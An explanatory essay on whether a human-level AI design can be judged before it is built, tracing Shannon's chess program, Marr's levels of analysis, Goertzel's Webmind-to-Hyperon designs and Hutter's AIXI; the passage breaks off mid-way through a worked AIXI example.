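# Can a human-level AI be designed on paper before it is built?

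## What it means to judge an AI design before it is built

An AI design is a description of a system's parts and how they work together, written before the system is finished. Some researchers have claimed to have such a design for a human-level AI, meaning a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. They said others could judge the design from its concepts and mathematics while much of the engineering was still open. Many of their colleagues disagree. Some think people learn how intelligence works by building and testing things, and others think nobody should run such a design before understanding it completely. This disagreement about method and evidence is older than any system now in use.

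In *The Webmind AI Engine*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2001) wrote that between 1997 and 2000 he and his colleagues at the company Webmind had turned a "promising but incomplete conceptual and mathematical design" into a comprehensive software design and had written a large amount of the code. The company had just collapsed, but with new funding he expected to finish a first version within 18 to 24 months. This program would know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from its experience. He expected it to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", but thought a version competitive with humans might follow within a couple of years. He listed three remaining challenges, which were making the software efficient enough, getting knowledge into it and tuning its parameters.

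It is hard to know what a reader in April 2001 should have made of this forecast. There was no finished program to test, only a document, some running code and a list of things left to do. The forecast depended almost entirely on that list. The remaining tasks may have been work that a competent, funded team could finish, or the items labelled "efficiency" or "tuning" may have included the real problem of building a mind. To judge a claim like this, one has to know which part of the design it is about and what the claimant means by saying that part will work.

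### The layers of a design

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) is a small case where all the layers are visible. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how one of the new general-purpose computers could play a tolerable game of chess. He outlined the programs without writing them out in full, so his work is a design on paper.

The top layer is the specification of what the system has to achieve. Shannon aimed for a chess program that played skilfully, perhaps as well as a good human player. He ruled out perfect play as impractical and merely legal play as trivial.

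The architecture comes next. It describes the main parts of the system, what each does and how they interact, without giving the full algorithms or code. Shannon's architecture had ten programs. One made a move on the board, six listed the possible moves of the six kinds of piece, one combined these into a list of all legal moves, one scored a position, and a master program used the others to choose what to play.

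An algorithm is the step-by-step procedure inside a part. Shannon's master program, for example, tries each of its own moves with every possible reply and scores the resulting positions. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the machine, so it plays the move whose worst outcome is best.

The implementation is the working code, data, hardware and tuned settings that turn the design into a running system. Shannon could only estimate what his chess program would need at this stage. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about 3,000 bits of working memory and about a billion evaluations. At one microsecond each, the evaluations for a single move would take more than 16 minutes.

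Tuning is part of the implementation, but it deserves a separate name because designers so often say it is the work that remains. Shannon's chess scoring formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It took off half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The half and the tenth were his rough estimates, and he thought the proper values should come from experiment.

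A missing number is a much smaller problem than a missing method. Shannon also wanted a machine that would learn from its mistakes, but he admitted that the methods thought of so far did not seem very practical. Learning was therefore a gap in the strict sense, which is a part of a design whose function is stated but whose working method is not yet known.

Although these questions were still open, Shannon wrote that he believed the approach "fundamentally sound", which is close to what Goertzel would write about a mind half a century later. Shannon was right about chess, though it took 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion. That machine, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it still searched ahead and scored the positions it reached. So a person can judge an architecture correctly while the layers beneath it are unfinished.

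### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT in the 1970s, made the best-known argument for studying the upper layers by themselves. He held that one can understand any information-processing machine at three levels: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the hardware it runs on.

Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two batches should change the total. Returning an item should cancel its price. For Marr, these conditions define addition, and we can see that they do without opening the machine. Strictly, they also allow a few odd alternatives, but those would not suit a shop. The procedure is a separate matter, since the register might use decimal digits and carry from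 right to left, or it might use binary. The hardware is separate again, since gears and transistors can carry out the same procedure.

Marr and Poggio called the levels "nearly independent" in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which presents an early version of the scheme with four levels instead of three. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (1977) drew the consequence for AI, arguing that once someone has established the theory of what a system must compute for a given problem, nobody has to do that work again, just as with a result in mathematics. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Mathematicians understand it fully without reference to any way of computing it, and either a fast program or an arrangement of lenses can carry it out. If intelligence is like that, a person could work out on paper what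 a mind has to compute, have others check the argument, and leave the procedures and machinery for later.

Marr called a problem with a clean theory a Type 1 problem, and warned that many problems may have no such theory. In a Type 2 problem, a large number of processes act at the same time and their interaction is "its own simplest description". He gave protein folding as a possible example. Only a few of the forces on the protein chain matter at any moment, but those few keep changing, so a theory that leaves some forces out will go wrong somewhere. The researchers who seemed to him to be making the most progress were simulating all the forces together and waiting for the chain to settle. Marr wrote that the principal difficulty of AI is that one can never be quite sure which type of problem one has, because failure to find a clean theory does not show that none exists.

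This counts against many paper designs. Marr said that the only possible virtue of a Type 2 solution might be that it works, and he thought people should judge very harshly any large program with little theory behind it that performed poorly or that nobody had yet implemented. Goertzel described a comprehensive AI system as one in which each part "gains its meaning largely from its interaction with the other parts", which is nearly Marr's description of a Type 2 solution. Goertzel also had a general theory of mind, more abstract than the software, and he would say that the theory is the thing to judge. It is unclear whether that theory was definite enough to settle what the software should do.

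Tomaso Poggio, Marr's collaborator, revised the levels 35 years later in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). He wanted more attention to the connections between levels, and he added two levels, learning and evolution, above computation. He pointed out that if engineers know how a machine can learn to recognise objects, they can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithms the trained machine uses. In that case nobody designs the finished ability beforehand. Keith Nishihara, whose comments Poggio printed with the note, replied that learning has its own theory, algorithms and mechanisms. If he is right, engineers can still design on paper how the system learns, but that design leaves open much of what it will have learned.

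The same note shows how judgement from the top level can mislead. Poggio thought deep learning networks "likely to be just a distraction" for anyone trying to understand learning in the brain. His reason, borrowed from Marr, was that nobody had said which functions such a network should implement, or why. Networks of that family now run the world's strongest AI systems. Poggio may still be right about brains, and his objection was reasonable, but a reader who took it as advice on what to build would have rejected an approach that worked.

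Peebles and Cooper found in *Thirty years after Marr's vision* that cognitive scientists had often played down or eliminated the middle level, that of procedures. This neglect is a problem for anyone judging an AI design, because the procedure largely determines what the design will cost to run.

### Four things "sound" can mean

A sound design is one that would do what its author claims if someone completed it. The claim, however, can be any of four:

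- **Possible in principle.** Some machine, given enough time and memory, could do what the design describes.
- **Sufficient.** Doing what the design describes would amount to human-level ability. A design can be perfectly coherent and still describe something less than that.
- **Affordable.** The system would run on computers that people can actually build, fast enough to be of use.
- **Safe.** The finished system would not do serious harm.

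Chess again makes a good test, this time with a cruder design that Shannon considered and rejected. The machine follows every legal move and every reply to the end of every possible game. It marks each ending as a win, loss or draw, then works backwards to find the best move now.

The design is possible in principle. Under the rules Shannon assumed, a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Every game therefore ends after a finite number of moves (he put the longest at 6,350), so the search ends too. The design is also sufficient, at least for chess, because the machine would win from every won position and never lose from a drawn one, and no human player can do better than that. Both conclusions follow from the rules of the game, so they can be reached without building the machine. Marr also granted that exhaustive search solves chess in principle, though he thought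 the computations people use to play were what was really interesting.

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives $10^{120}$ variations. He wrote that a machine calculating one variation per microsecond would need "over $10^{90}$ years" to choose its first move. That is true but much too low, since his figures give about $3 \times 10^{106}$ years. A computer a billion times faster would still need about $3 \times 10^{97}$ years.

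A better procedure saves much more time, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position and the machine needs to work out the result of each position only once. Shannon estimated that there are only about $10^{43}$ positions. At one per microsecond, the machine would need some $3 \times 10^{29}$ years, which is an improvement by a factor of $10^{77}$ but still far too slow to be useful. Both versions have the same specification, so nobody could have determined the running time from the specification alone.

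Some paper designs avoid this failure, such as one for the game of Nim, in which players take matches from several piles. To find out who is winning, a player writes the size of each pile in binary, one above the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. A machine that applies this test plays perfectly with very little computation. The design left only minor details to work out, and Westinghouse had already exhibited such a machine by the time Shannon wrote. Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find so short a test for chess, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

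We can also prove that something is possible without learning how to do it. Shannon proved in a few lines that if chess players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw, but his proof doesn't help anyone choose a good move. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either.

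Shannon had no reason to write about safety. His machine can only name chess moves, so it is harmless however well or badly it searches, and the argument about perfect play has no bearing on that. Goertzel's system was to have no such limit, since he hoped it would eventually rewrite its own source code. He also described the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning systems that preserve, through every rewrite, the part of their code that requires them to be friendly to people. Showing that a design would produce great intelligence does not show whether it has that property.

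Someone can have a system's full design and still not know what the system will do. Shannon noted that a chess programmer could in theory work out the program's every move in advance, but that in practice the calculation would take far too long. The programmer can sometimes prove something general, for instance that exhaustive search never turns a won position into a draw or a loss. Showing on paper that an AI design is safe would need proofs or arguments of that sort, about a system far less tidy than a chess program.

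### Where the positions part

Four positions on this question have had serious defenders. Goertzel and those who share his view hold that an architecture can be judged once it is complete, and that the remaining work is engineering. Theorists who follow Marcus Hutter want to define intelligence exactly before looking for practical designs. Hutter's AIXI, for example, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run. Experimenters hold that nobody knows which ideas work until a system has run, so the design has to follow the results. A fourth group, concerned mainly with safety, holds that people must thoroughly understand a powerful design before they run it.

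People who judge such designs disagree about three things. The first is whether the gaps in a design are minor. Experiments could settle Shannon's rough coefficients, but his machine that learns from its mistakes was a research problem, and it is much harder to tell these two kinds of gap apart in a design for a whole mind. The second is whether what an unfinished system can already do is evidence about the finished one. Goertzel thought it was. He reported that the settings that worked best for a module on its own were generally at least acceptable when the module ran with the others, and he took this as a reason to expect that tuning the whole system would succeed. The third is what to conclude from the field's record. Researchers have been announcing for some seventy years that human-level AI is near, and anyone who says so again because of a design has to explain what it has that earlier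 designs lacked.

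## The case for a complete architecture with details left open

Ben Goertzel has worked on one family of designs for about thirty years, starting with Webmind, followed by Novamente in 2001, CogPrime, which he set out at length in 2012, and Hyperon, the current version. He and his colleagues rewrote the code several times and replaced many parts, but the main claim hardly changed. Goertzel thinks people already know enough about the architecture of a human-level AI to build one, and that most of what remains is implementation, tuning and teaching. Other researchers, including Yann LeCun in 2022, have published architectures with parts still open, but few have worked one out at such length.

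By 2012 researchers had good algorithms for reasoning, learning and search, but nobody had combined them into anything like a mind. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) suggested that this was because intelligence depends on structures that emerge across everything a system knows, and no single known algorithm produces them. Combining several algorithms had not worked either, because separate research communities had developed them on different principles and tuned them for different tasks. Evolution had fitted the parts of the brain to one another, as it had the organs of the body, but no engineer had yet done the same for software.

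Ben Goertzel called the missing ingredient cognitive synergy. He hypothesized that general intelligence arises only when several different learning and memory processes help one another. If he is right, improving each part separately will not produce general intelligence, and someone has to design the whole first. Anyone who has done that may be much closer to success than one would guess from the state of the program.

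Goertzel's other main argument is about computing power. Marcus Hutter had shown that a very simple program could be as intelligent as anyone likes if computing power were unlimited. Goertzel concluded that the practical problem is essentially one of efficiency. One method could surely handle every kind of knowledge in principle, but he expected it to be far too slow, so he wanted a specialised method for each kind.

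### How CogPrime would work

CogPrime has six kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning.

| Memory | What it holds | How CogPrime stores it | Main process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Nodes and links with probabilities | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a logic for uncertain premises |
| Procedural | How to do things | Short programs | Trial-and-improvement search for easy problems; MOSES, an evolutionary search, for hard ones |
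| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | Simulations | An internal simulator of the world |
| Attentional | What matters now | Importance values and associations | ECAN, an artificial economy |
| Intentional | Goals | Logical links | PLN and ECAN together |
| Sensory | Perception and movement | Mostly a layered neural network | Learning inside that network |

A shared network called the AtomSpace connects them. It consists of nodes and links, both of which Goertzel calls Atoms. For example, a link labelled "eat" from "cat" to "mouse" records that cats eat mice. Links can also join more than two things, or point to other links.

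Every Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value gives a probability and the amount of evidence behind it, so the system can distinguish a well-tested belief from a guess. The attention value gives the Atom's short-term and long-term importance. ECAN transfers importance from goals to whatever seems useful for achieving them, and some of it then spreads to associated Atoms. The few Atoms with the most short-term importance get most of the processing.

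The AtomSpace also stores many concepts in two ways. "Cat" would have a small "key" of definite facts and strong associations, and a large "map" of weak associations spread across the network. Activating either tends to activate the other, and the system could roughly rebuild a lost key from the map. Goertzel conjectured that this would combine the strengths of logic with those of neural networks.

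Action depends on rules of the form

$$C \wedge P \rightarrow G,$$

which means that in context $C$, carrying out procedure $P$ will achieve goal $G$ with some probability. Much of the system's learning consists of filling in whichever part is missing. Goertzel illustrated this with a virtual dog. If a ball is present and the owner calls "fetch" ($C$), and the goal is to please the owner ($G$), MOSES searches for a procedure that works. If the dog already has begging as a way to get food, PLN looks for a context in which begging is likely to succeed, probably one with a friendly person in it. When all three parts are known, PLN estimates the probability from past cases.

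The processes need one another because each gets stuck on its own. Suppose a robot in a preschool has to judge whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN reasons backwards from the question, listing the rules and stored facts that might answer it and estimating how promising each one is. If none looks promising, the system gives MOSES a list of people who became regular visitors and a list of people who did not, and MOSES searches for a small program that separates them. It might find that older men in ties tend not to come back. That rule doesn't quite cover Bob, an older man in a tuxedo, but PLN can treat a tuxedo as similar to a tie and extend the rule to him.

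### A request for something new

The overview also follows one task through the whole system. A human teacher tells a CogPrime agent, "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before."

Language tools turn the sentence into Atoms, and the system retrieves memories of earlier block-building. One of its built-in goals is to please the teacher. There is now a clear way to do that, so the goal receives a lot of short-term importance and passes some on to the subgoal of building something the teacher will like. The system has learned rules from experience about what helps with such subgoals. One is to try a structure in the simulator before using real blocks. Another is that newly formed concepts often surprise people, so the system gives more importance to a process that blends old concepts into new ones. This process produces a lot of material that the system discards or stores for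 later, but it also produces "car-man".

The system now needs to build one. MOSES or the simpler search looks for a procedure for making an arm. PLN predicts how a structure will behave, for instance that a tall, thin one may fall over. Simulations of the teacher's reactions help the system choose between candidates. When an attempt fails, its Atoms lose short-term importance but may keep enough long-term importance for the system to recall them later. After a few failed attempts, the agent builds something with four wheels, a chassis, a torso, arms and a head. The teacher calls it beautiful and asks what it is, and the agent replies that it is a car man. The praise sends importance back to the Atoms and processes that contributed, which makes the system more likely to use them again.

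Goertzel presented this as a thought experiment about a completed system. It makes the architecture much easier to understand, because it shows what each part does and what would be missing without it. But it assumes that every step succeeds. The hardest step is probably choosing "car-man" from among all the blends the system produces. Inference and simulation could make that choice, but Goertzel did not estimate how many blends the system would have to examine, or how often it would pick a good one. The task is feasible if the system has to examine a few dozen blends, but it would never finish if it had to examine many millions.

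Goertzel admitted that a specialised program could do this task much more simply. He chose it because it uses nearly every process in CogPrime, and he thought that a system that could do it the intended way would be fairly close to adult human-level intelligence. He also thought that nobody could test the design meaningfully until nearly all of it was running, so he did not expect an unfinished version to look impressive.

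### The argument as a list of premises

Goertzel listed fourteen "key claims" and wrote that a reader who accepts them should probably accept CogPrime as a viable approach. The claims have quite different kinds of support.

| Claim | Content | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system can reach general intelligence by using perception and memory to predict which actions will achieve its goals | Judgement |
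| 2 | On affordable hardware, it needs different methods for different kinds of memory | Psychology, brain anatomy and programming experience |
| 3 | The learning processes must help one another past bottlenecks | Judgement, with observations in simple cases |
| 4 | Memory must be both local and spread out | Judgement |
| 5 | The system needs senses and abilities to act that roughly resemble ours | Psychology |
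| 6 | A path like human childhood is a sensible way to develop it | Psychology |
| 7 | Teachers should mix instruction, imitation, reward and free exploration | Psychology, with simple experiments on virtual pets |
| 8 | The system can start with ready-made language tools and improve them through experience | Judgement |
| 9 | With the right mechanisms and surroundings, complex structures such as a model of itself will emerge | Judgement |
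| 10 | PLN, MOSES, ECAN and the other chosen components are good ones | Mathematics and experiment for some, judgement for others |
| 11 | The system should find large patterns in its own memory and store them as new items | Judgement |
| 12 | Every learning process should favour simple solutions | Mathematical theory and judgement |
| 13 | With sensible ethical goals, the system would behave better than any human | Judgement |
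| 14 | Once advanced enough, it could radically improve itself | Judgement |

Claim 2 has good support. The human brain has special structures for different kinds of memory (the cerebellum, for example, is important for learned movements), and programmers have long found that one data structure rarely suits every job. Support for Claim 10 is more uneven. Goertzel reported significant evidence that MOSES beat an older evolutionary method on relevant problems, but said it still needed testing on complex ones. His team had done no sophisticated experiments with the neural network that was to handle perception.

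Goertzel wrote that not all of his ideas had to be entirely correct for the project to succeed. If PLN failed, for example, he could look for another logic. Multiplying the probabilities of his claims is too harsh a test, because the claims are related and several only call a component "one good way" of doing something. Human-level AI does not depend on claims 13 and 14, which concern ethics and self-improvement. If the other twelve each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all twelve hold would be only about 28 per cent.

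He could not replace claim 3 so easily. The number of possible lines of reasoning grows explosively with their length, as does the number of possible programs, and neither PLN nor MOSES solves this problem alone. In CogPrime each is supposed to cut down the other's search, with ECAN's help, and Goertzel wrote that without these synergies the mechanisms would "succumb to combinatorial explosions". If claim 3 is false, the whole design would therefore need too much computation. His reasons for believing it were "essentially qualitative", since he had proved no theorems about the synergies and had seen them only in simple cases. A year earlier, *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel et al., 2011) also presented the idea as a hypothesis.

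One might hope that Goertzel's theory of mind would supply the missing support, and parts of it are exact. The theory treats a mind as a collection of patterns, where a pattern represents something by means of something simpler. Let $c$ measure complexity and $d$ the distance between two things. If $P$ produces $F(P)$, its strength as a pattern in $X$ is

$$\left(\left(1-\frac{d(F(P),X)}{c(X)}\right)\frac{c(X)-c(P)}{c(X)}\right)^{+}$$

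where the plus sign turns negative values into zero. So a 200-bit program that exactly reproduces a 1,000-bit image has strength 0.8. If its output differs from the image by 100 bits, the strength falls to 0.72.

This definition is clear enough, but an engineer cannot work out from it whether to use PLN, or whether PLN and MOSES will help each other. Goertzel wrote that his philosophical principles would fit "a very wide variety" of designs and that he had not derived CogPrime directly from them. He had begun with cognitive psychology and existing algorithms, then shaped the combination until it seemed to satisfy the principles. So the theory guided his choices and let him check them, but it did not determine what the software should do.

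Goertzel and others have tried to define synergy precisely. One idea in the 2012 overview is to treat each kind of knowledge as a space in which distances can be measured. Synergy then means that the path to a goal is shorter in a space that combines several kinds of knowledge than in a space with only one. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) goes further, but describes its own arguments about the architecture as somewhat "hand-wavy" and the work as an early milestone. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel restated the idea, arguing that each process must recognise when it lacks the information to do its job and then draw on processes that deal with other kinds of knowledge. That requirement is sensible, but a system can meet it and still be too slow, because drawing on other processes takes time and may produce nothing useful.

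Goertzel acknowledged in 2012 that "we cannot know for sure" how much the CogPrime design would achieve, and that mathematics was not yet adequate to analyse how such a complex system would behave. He also compared human-level AI with powered flight, saying it would look like magic until someone did it and ordinary afterwards. The comparison partly supports his case, because careful engineering did produce aircraft. But an aircraft designer today can calculate a good deal about a wing before it is built, and nobody can do a similar calculation for CogPrime.

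### What the critics said in 2004

Goertzel had heard most of the obvious objections before he wrote the overview. In December 2004 he posted an extract from a draft book on Novamente to a mailing list. The post, *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, lists four complaints from readers who believed some design for a general AI was possible but doubted his.

Some readers thought the design was too complicated, with too many parts to coordinate and too many things that could go wrong. Goertzel agreed that it was complicated and wished it were simpler, but said that every simpler design he had found seemed clearly unworkable, and that the brain is also very complicated. This is a fair answer to anyone who has no better design to offer, but it doesn't make the parts easier to coordinate.

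Others thought the learning algorithms were too weak, and that a mind would need something more innovative or efficient. Novamente relied on two methods that did roughly the jobs of MOSES and PLN in the later design. Goertzel thought a hybrid of the two would be enough, and complained that nobody who made this objection could name the better algorithm. But he also said that if closer integration allowed the system to learn programs of 500 to 1,000 nodes, it would almost surely need no other learning algorithm. A paper design needs more claims like this, because people can check them. The 2012 overview reports no such result and still lists complex procedure learning as something to test, so the objection was at least open eight years later.

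Another complaint was that Goertzel had programmed in too much instead of letting the system organise itself through learning. He liked that idea in principle but thought it infeasible with realistic time, memory and processing power, and he pointed out that the brain also seems to have a lot built in. This was a reasonable answer in 2004, but it depended on the computing power available, which has grown enormously since. The strongest systems today learn most of what they can do from data.

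The last group thought that logic should emerge from simpler processes rather than be programmed in. Goertzel replied that Novamente used probabilistic logic for low-level patterns as well as for explicit reasoning. Its designers had supplied the rules of inference but did not plan to type in all its knowledge as facts. He compared these rules to the brain's built-in ways of strengthening connections between neurons. He didn't expect to convince these critics. He said that almost nobody who had seriously studied the design thought it foolish, though many thought he was too confident.

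### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel's April 2001 essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* recounts the development of Webmind. He had spent years trying and failing to turn his ideas into a rigorous mathematical theory of mind. A prototype he built in 1994 ran out of memory and did little else. A new version followed in 1997, funding arrived in early 1998, and by 1999 the modules for reasoning, language, learning and motivation were beginning to work together. The team thought it was close to succeeding, but the growing complexity was straining the code, and they decided to rewrite the core from scratch.

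In 2000 the team added ways for the program to learn from its own actions and from people. After that they had no new ideas for the design, which Goertzel took as a sign that it was complete. They could go through a textbook on cognitive science or psychology and explain how the design accounted for every aspect of mind described there. By the end of the year they had written nearly all the code and again thought they were close to their goal.

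The team finished version 0.5 at the start of 2001. It was the first version to have all the modules working together, but it had two problems. It had hundreds of parameters that interacted in complicated ways, and it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. Each problem made the other worse, because a slow system makes it hard to run the experiments that tuning requires. Even 200 parameters with only two possible values each would give about $10^{60}$ combinations, so tuning was feasible only if the engineers could set most of the parameters more or less separately. The team had thought of radical design changes, and its experiments suggested that these would make the system several orders of magnitude faster. One engineer had just rewritten the most critical parts of the thought process in about 5,000 lines of C, while the system had over 750,000 lines of Java. Goertzel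 called the system three-quarters finished.

By then Webmind Inc. had no money. It announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely because an overseas media firm had withdrawn from a multimillion-dollar investment at the last moment. The announcement said the AI Engine was due to be completed in mid-2002, but that same month Goertzel was asking for 18 to 24 months from new funding, so the date had already slipped.

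Novamente, the successor, was a new system in a different programming language, and for years it was a spare-time project. At the end of 2004, Goertzel's nonprofit institute was trying to raise $80,000 to reach its next milestone within a year. The milestone was an agent that could move about and use language in a simulated world. In an early 2007 talk, Goertzel (2007) said that work on the simulated world was just getting started and that the agent was learning very simple tasks such as playing fetch. The team had implemented "maybe 40 percent" of the design, and three people had recently begun to work on it full time. He thought Novamente could reach general intelligence in five years if it got enough funding and everything went right. He suggested 2020 for the field as a whole, given a concerted funding effort. He also admitted that he and his colleagues might not be clever enough, or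 that their designs might fail.

The fall from three-quarters in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2007 does not show that the project had gone backwards, because the team had started a new program. But both figures measure how much of a design the team had turned into code, not how close the system was to thinking. A program can be 90 per cent complete by this measure while the whole problem remains unsolved in the missing tenth.

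Some parts of the design did run. In 2007 and 2008 a variant of the software controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation and reward and responded to simple commands, though Goertzel did not claim they were as intelligent as real dogs. In 2009 and 2010 the team ran preliminary experiments on a small humanoid robot, with what he called an extremely simplistic connection between the reasoning software and the robot's senses and movements. By 2012 the code was part of OpenCog, an open-source framework within which he hoped to complete the CogPrime design. He and two colleagues published the full version of the design in 2014 as a two-volume book of more than a thousand pages.

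OpenCog later became Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) says that the developers designed the new framework largely, though not only, to meet the needs of CogPrime, and that people may use it to explore other architectures. CogPrime is still the default, but the paper says it may "heavily evolve" as the hands-on work proceeds. This attitude is sensible for a research project, but it is a weaker claim than the one Goertzel made about Webmind in 2000, when he thought the design was final.

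In late 2025 Goertzel published a white paper that combines Hyperon with a cognitive architecture called PRIMUS. According to MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), the two join symbolic reasoning and neural learning through a shared memory. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a summary for students, describes how developers could attach existing neural networks to that memory so that the reasoning processes can use what the networks have learned. A large language model could then be one component among several. In recent years Goertzel has predicted human-level AI around 2029.

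Adding language models is consistent with synergy, since the theory always called for different methods that help one another. It is also a partial concession to Goertzel's critics. In 2004 he thought two learning methods would be enough, while they suspected that something more powerful was missing. Developers can now add networks that other people trained by a different approach. If the combined system does well, it will be hard to tell how much the architecture contributed unless someone also tests the networks on their own.

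### Money or design

Goertzel usually blames the delays on lack of money, and there is much truth in this. Webmind closed when an investor withdrew, and Novamente had almost no full-time staff for its first five years. In the 2012 overview, Goertzel estimated that a design like CogPrime needs at least dozens of expert person-years to refine, implement and test. Word processors and operating systems often need as much, and a tiny team's failure to finish one wouldn't show that its design was wrong.

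Peter Voss, another independent AI researcher, made a similar argument, which Goertzel quoted in 2001. Voss estimated that 80 per cent of people in AI do not want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funders push 80 per cent of the others towards different work, and that 80 per cent of those who remain start from wrong ideas. That leaves 0.8 per cent of the field with basically correct ideas, and Voss thought nearly all of these people lacked the resources to carry them out. He may have been right about journals and funders. But everyone with a design counts himself among the 0.8 per cent, including the people whose ideas are wrong, so an outsider cannot use the argument to choose between designs.

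Webmind is the best evidence that lack of money isn't the whole explanation. Its AI team had 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. Even an average of 20 people over three years would be 60 person-years, within the range Goertzel later gave for CogPrime. Much of that time went into learning what not to do, so it isn't a fair test of the later design, but the team found the problems with speed and tuning while the company was still paying salaries. Although Goertzel thought better marketing might have kept the company alive, he wrote in the 2001 essay that there had been no real way to speed up the work, because this kind of research involves many dead ends.

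The method also partly caused the shortage of money. Investors and funding bodies like to see results before they pay for more work, but Goertzel's design would show its most important result only when it was nearly complete. He knew this in 2004, when he hoped to get Novamente to do something exciting enough to attract proper funding. A design whose parts became useful one by one would have been easier to fund, and other people could have tested the parts along the way.

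The history does not refute the architecture, since nobody has built all of it, but it is stronger evidence against the claim that only engineering was left. Goertzel believed in 2000 that the design was complete, and in the following months the system proved hundreds of times too slow to teach. Cognitive synergy was supposed to prevent that kind of failure by keeping the searches small. More money would have bought faster machines and more time for tuning, but no budget can keep up with a combinatorial explosion. A funder would therefore have helped most by paying for a test of synergy itself. Researchers could have run the same processes on harder and harder problems, first separately and then together, and measured whether the advantage of working together grew.

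## The case for starting from a mathematical theory of intelligence

Goertzel took Marcus Hutter's result about unlimited computing power as a reason to focus on efficiency, and therefore on an architecture. Hutter thought the unlimited case should be solved exactly first, because otherwise it is unclear what an architecture should approximate.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, asked which problems would still be hard if computing power were unlimited. Chess would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard because nobody has precisely defined those problems, let alone written a procedure that solves them. He concluded that the problem of AI had not yet been properly defined, and he proposed AIXI as a definition.

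The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, applied the same reasoning to safety research in Nate Soares's essay *MIRI's Approach* (2015). Soares began with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 argument that a famous chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, must be a hoax. It was a hoax, but Poe relied partly on the mistaken belief that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess move does not. Even a good engineer who shared this confusion could not have started on a practical chess program. Shannon's paper cleared up the confusion 114 years later, even though practical programs never search to the end of the game, as its method requires.

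Soares argued that, in general, programmers who cannot say how they would write a program for an arbitrarily large computer probably lack some important concept and are not ready to write the practical version. He pointed out that Turing and Church had worked out the theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to. DeepMind's founders also counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, a theoretical work in Hutter's tradition, among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

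These are good examples, but Soares picked them knowing that they had all succeeded. He acknowledged that researchers were already improving neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well. Also, a machine with unlimited computing power never needs to decide what to ignore, and deciding what to ignore may be a large part of intelligence. If so, a correct solution for such a machine could still give an engineer very little help.

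### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle $k$, the AIXI agent outputs an action $a_k$, and its environment then returns a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible up to the last cycle, $m$.

The agent starts without knowing what sort of world it is in, so the calculation covers every world that a computer program could simulate. A world here is a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Ray Solomonoff had worked out in the 1960s how to weigh such programs. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program. This is an exact version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, except that complicated explanations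 stay in the calculation with less weight unless their output disagrees with what the agent has perceived.

Hutter combined these weights with the standard theory of planning. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=x_1\ldots x_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into exactly the percepts $x_1$ to $x_m$. Everything before cycle $k$ has already happened, so only programs that reproduce the whole history count. The bracket adds the rewards from now until the end. Each $\sum_{x_i}$ covers all the percepts that might arrive in cycle $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ assumes the agent will choose its best action at that point, using everything it has seen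 by then. The $\arg\max$ picks the present action with the highest total. Shannon's chess program makes a similar calculation, but it assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average over worlds.

Suppose the agent has two buttons, and only three worlds are possible.

| World | Length of program | Weight | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
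| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

The agent has pressed the left button once and received 2. That rules out C, even though C started with the largest weight. The result doesn't favor A or B over the other, so A is still twice as likely as B. Two presses remain.

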